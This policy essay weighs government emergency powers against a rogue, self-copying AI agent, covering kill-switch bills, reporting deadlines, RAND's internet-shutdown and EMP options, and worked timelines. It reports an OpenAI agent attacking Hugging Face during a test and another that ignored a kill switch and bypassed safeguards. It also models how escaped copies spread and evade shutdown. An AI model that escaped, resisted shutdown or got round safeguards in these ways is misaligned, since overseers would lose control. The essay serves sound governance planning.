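The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. The bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, and its rules apply to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents began their attack during a test, using an unreleased model. The bill also leaves out systems that earned their operator less than $500 million in the previous year, which could exempt a capable model that anyone can download for free.

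ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that three more bills appeared in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents. An attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act failed in the Senate on 16 September, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate bill of the same name on 24 September.

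Anthropic's draft bill relies on a court. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an independent evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a serious danger. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. No other agency could order a halt. This could work well for a model due to launch next month, but an agent that is already copying itself would continue to do so during the hearing.

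California's proposal deals more directly with emergencies. Under recommendations Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November, the state could order a company to disable a dangerous system, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news report. The developer would have to act first, and the state would intervene only if the danger was grave and the developer couldn't or wouldn't stop it. Companies would prepare their shutdown procedures with cloud providers, and independent experts would test them regularly. According to the recommendations, though, models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

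Critics question what would trigger these powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Unless lawmakers settle these questions beforehand, officials would have to argue about them during the incident.

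### Reporting deadlines

Most reporting deadlines in law or under discussion are measured in days.

| Rule | Status in late November 2026 | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use; companies choose whether to sign | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
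| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | 48 hours; 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk |

In the EU code, a cybersecurity breach includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. Suppose a developer discovers one escaped copy, and the number of copies doubles every day. If the copies found enough chips to run on, there would be 8 by New York's 72-hour deadline, 32 by the EU's five-day deadline and about 33,000 by California's 15-day deadline. A government that first heard of the agent at one of these deadlines could not take part in a decision due within hours.

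These deadlines also don't shorten the detection delay, but a report can help officials warn the next victim or spot a pattern across companies. A legal duty to report might have shortened the 84 days that the Australian government waited in the Medicare case.

In an emergency, the first report needs to be more like a telephone call. Governments could require a company to tell a duty officer within an hour that it suspects an escape, giving a few facts and no legal analysis, and to send the full report days later. Some calls would be false alarms, but that would be tolerable if officials used the calls to prepare and didn't treat each one as grounds for a shutdown.

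### Could a government shut down the internet?

Even the most powerful government probably couldn't remove an AI that had spread around the world. In the RAND analysis *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. He assumed officials had already established that the AI posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and he excluded local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

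#### AI against AI

A government could release specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete it. The defenders would have a big advantage because they could run their tools in whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever chips it could find.

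Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they remain highly speculative. A countermeasure AI that needs permission for every step may be too slow to stop the rogue agent, but giving it more freedom could let it escape human control too. Gruetzemacher lists countermeasure AI among his mildest measures, which seems optimistic given that it might have to break into other people's machines.

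#### Cutting the network

An internet shutdown would try to stop the agent's copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

Officials could stop the largest network companies from announcing the routes that data should take. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the US government would need to control nearly all of them at once.

They could instead attack the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. This may be more practical because twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the information, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. People would then lose their usual way of finding websites, but a capable agent might barely be affected because it could use numerical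 addresses directly.

Governments could also disconnect cables. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still work, and a complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

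None of this would delete any copies of the agent. Responders would still have to find them and organise the search without the internet. The harm would start immediately, since hospitals, banks, traffic control and the emergency services all depend on the network.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

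(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

The military would have to space out the explosions to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that would take. The pulse might also fail to disable its target, because a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside about tenfold, and many data centres may offer similar protection. The power grid could fail, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

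### How sure would officials need to be?

A simple rule shows why drastic measures need more certainty. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, s the chance that a measure works if it is, L the loss it would prevent and H the harm the measure itself causes. Acting makes sense only if

p × s × L > H

which means that p has to be greater than H / (s × L).

The following figures are invented. Suspending a cloud account might cost an innocent customer $10,000 and have a 50 per cent chance of preventing $10 million in damage, so officials would need to be only 0.2 per cent sure that the threat was real. Shutting down a whole cloud region might cost $1 billion and have a 60 per cent chance of preventing $2 billion in damage, so they would need to be about 83 per cent sure. If the chance of success fell to 40 per cent, the shutdown wouldn't be worthwhile even if they were certain.

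Attribution took about a week both in RAND's exercise and in the real attack on Hugging Face. A minister who demanded 83 per cent certainty before shutting down a cloud region would probably act too late if there were only hours to respond. Governments could lower the standard of proof, but making a shutdown less harmful is safer. Gruetzemacher recommends investing in backup supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders are more likely to authorise a necessary shutdown if they know the country can cope with it.

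### Should governments be able to act within hours?

Supporters of fast powers can point to situations that companies handle badly on their own. If an agent has copies running at ten providers, and each provider has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the copies it hosts in time, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11 per cent. A government that alerted all of them and followed up with orders might raise each provider's chance to 99 per cent, and the overall chance to about 90 per cent.

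A provider reluctant to cut off a paying agent might also reconsider if it faced a fine of $20 million a day. The threat would probably have most of its effect without anyone having to issue an order.

Attacks on infrastructure are the most serious case. If an agent is interfering with a city's water supply, a cloud provider can suspend the agent's account but can't decide which hospitals should switch to backup systems. Officials need to be able to make that decision the same evening. But much of the government's work in such a case is issuing warnings and giving practical help, which doesn't require the power to shut down an AI model.

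Opponents reply that officials would often act before they knew what was happening. Attribution is slow, and a hasty order could hit a business that has done nothing wrong. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's article that companies' work could stop overnight if a model they rely on disappeared. Small firms that depend on a single model would suffer most. The harm can also cross borders. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee warned after the June order that British scientists could lose access to AI "at a whim".

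Abuse is harder to guard against than honest error. An official who can stop a product in an afternoon without publishing any findings could use that power against a company that has annoyed the government. The June order doesn't show that this has happened, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out while the order stays secret.

Another, more practical objection is that companies can shut down their own agents more directly than governments can. If a developer can stop its agent in an hour, a government order that takes three hours to draft adds nothing. And if nobody knows where the agent's copies are, an order is useless however quickly it arrives. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that responders "have to find all of it" before they can shut it down.

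The arguments for speed mostly support small orders to particular companies, while the objections are strongest against large shutdowns, so it's possible to accept most of both. For example, taking a long time to work out who is responsible for an attack matters little if the order only blocks outgoing traffic from the one account that is attacking a water company.

### Orders prepared in advance

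The best compromise is a narrow order that a legislature authorises before any incident. The law would name the official who can issue it, the evidence required and the steps a company may have to take. The official might be able to make a company suspend an account, block its outgoing traffic and preserve its data, but not turn off a region's power.

The evidence should be something a duty officer can check at night, so "an imminent catastrophe" is too vague. A better test might be that an account is attacking other systems, its owner can't explain why, and the provider has failed to act within an hour of hearing about it.

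The order should also expire, perhaps after 48 hours, unless a judge renews it. The judge would review the order after it took effect, so the review would not delay the emergency response. British emergency regulations already work similarly, with Parliament in the judge's place. California's proposed orders would remain in force during an appeal, so appealing would not delay them, but an automatic expiry date would protect companies if the appeal took months. The government should have to publish its reasons once the danger has passed and compensate customers who were cut off by mistake.

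A legal order to stop an agent still has to work in practice. Tom's Hardware reports that an OpenAI agent once failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several safeguards until someone stopped it manually. Regular independent tests, an idea from California, could reveal such problems before an emergency. Governments could also test themselves by phoning the responsible officials on a Sunday and timing how long they take to issue a practice order.

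Vermeer similarly argues that governments should coordinate with partners before a crisis so that each can act quickly at home, because measures that one country takes alone are likely to fail. An American order doesn't bind a provider in Finland, but Finnish officials could have a matching order ready.

### Three cases

Who has to act first depends mainly on where the agent is running. The response still succeeds only if detection, attribution, decision and execution together take less time than the agent needs to become entrenched (D + A + G + X < T).

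| Where the agent runs | Who must act first | By when | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer's machines | The developer | Before the weights leave, which takes between 13 minutes and 22 hours for a terabyte | Order a stop if the developer refuses |
| One rented cloud account | The cloud provider | Before a second copy starts elsewhere, perhaps half an hour to five hours after the first | Have an order ready in case the provider refuses |
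| Clouds in several countries | Every provider, after a shared alert | At least half the copies within each doubling time | Alert providers within hours; compel those that refuse |

While the agent is still on the developer's machines, the safest deadline for stopping it is the moment a full copy of the weights gets out, even though one outside copy isn't yet entrenched. Suppose the developer limits outgoing traffic so that a terabyte takes 22 hours to leave. If staff notice the transfer after 2 hours and need another 5.5 to stop the agent, the time OpenAI needed in July, they finish with 14.5 hours to spare. Without the limit, the weights could be gone in 13 minutes, too fast for any government to help, so a traffic limit is more useful here than an emergency power.

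Suppose an agent running on a single rented cloud needs five hours to start its first outside copy and five more to start a second at another company, so T is 10 hours. The provider notices after 4 hours, takes an hour to decide and suspends the account half an hour later. The response takes 5.5 hours in total and requires no government action.

If the provider refuses, officials have to compel it. If they need 8 hours to find a legal power and draft an order, the total is 13.5 hours, which is too late. If they already have an order prepared and can issue it in 2 hours, the total is 7.5 hours. This is the clearest case for a government power that works within hours, but it depends on the agent finding chips quickly. If a chip shortage delays the second copy by three days, officials have time to go to court first.

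**Across several countries.** Here the agent is already entrenched, so responders can no longer meet the original condition, but they can still reduce the number of copies. Suppose that ten providers in different countries each host one copy, and that eight suspend their accounts within hours of a shared alert. The other two refuse. The two remaining copies would grow back to ten in

log₂(10/2) ≈ 2.3 doubling times

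If the copies double every day, governments have a little over two days to compel the two providers before the early gains are lost. If they double every week, governments have about 16 days, which may be enough for a foreign court to hear the case. If they double every hour, governments have only about two hours and 20 minutes, and the two host governments would need to have orders prepared in advance.
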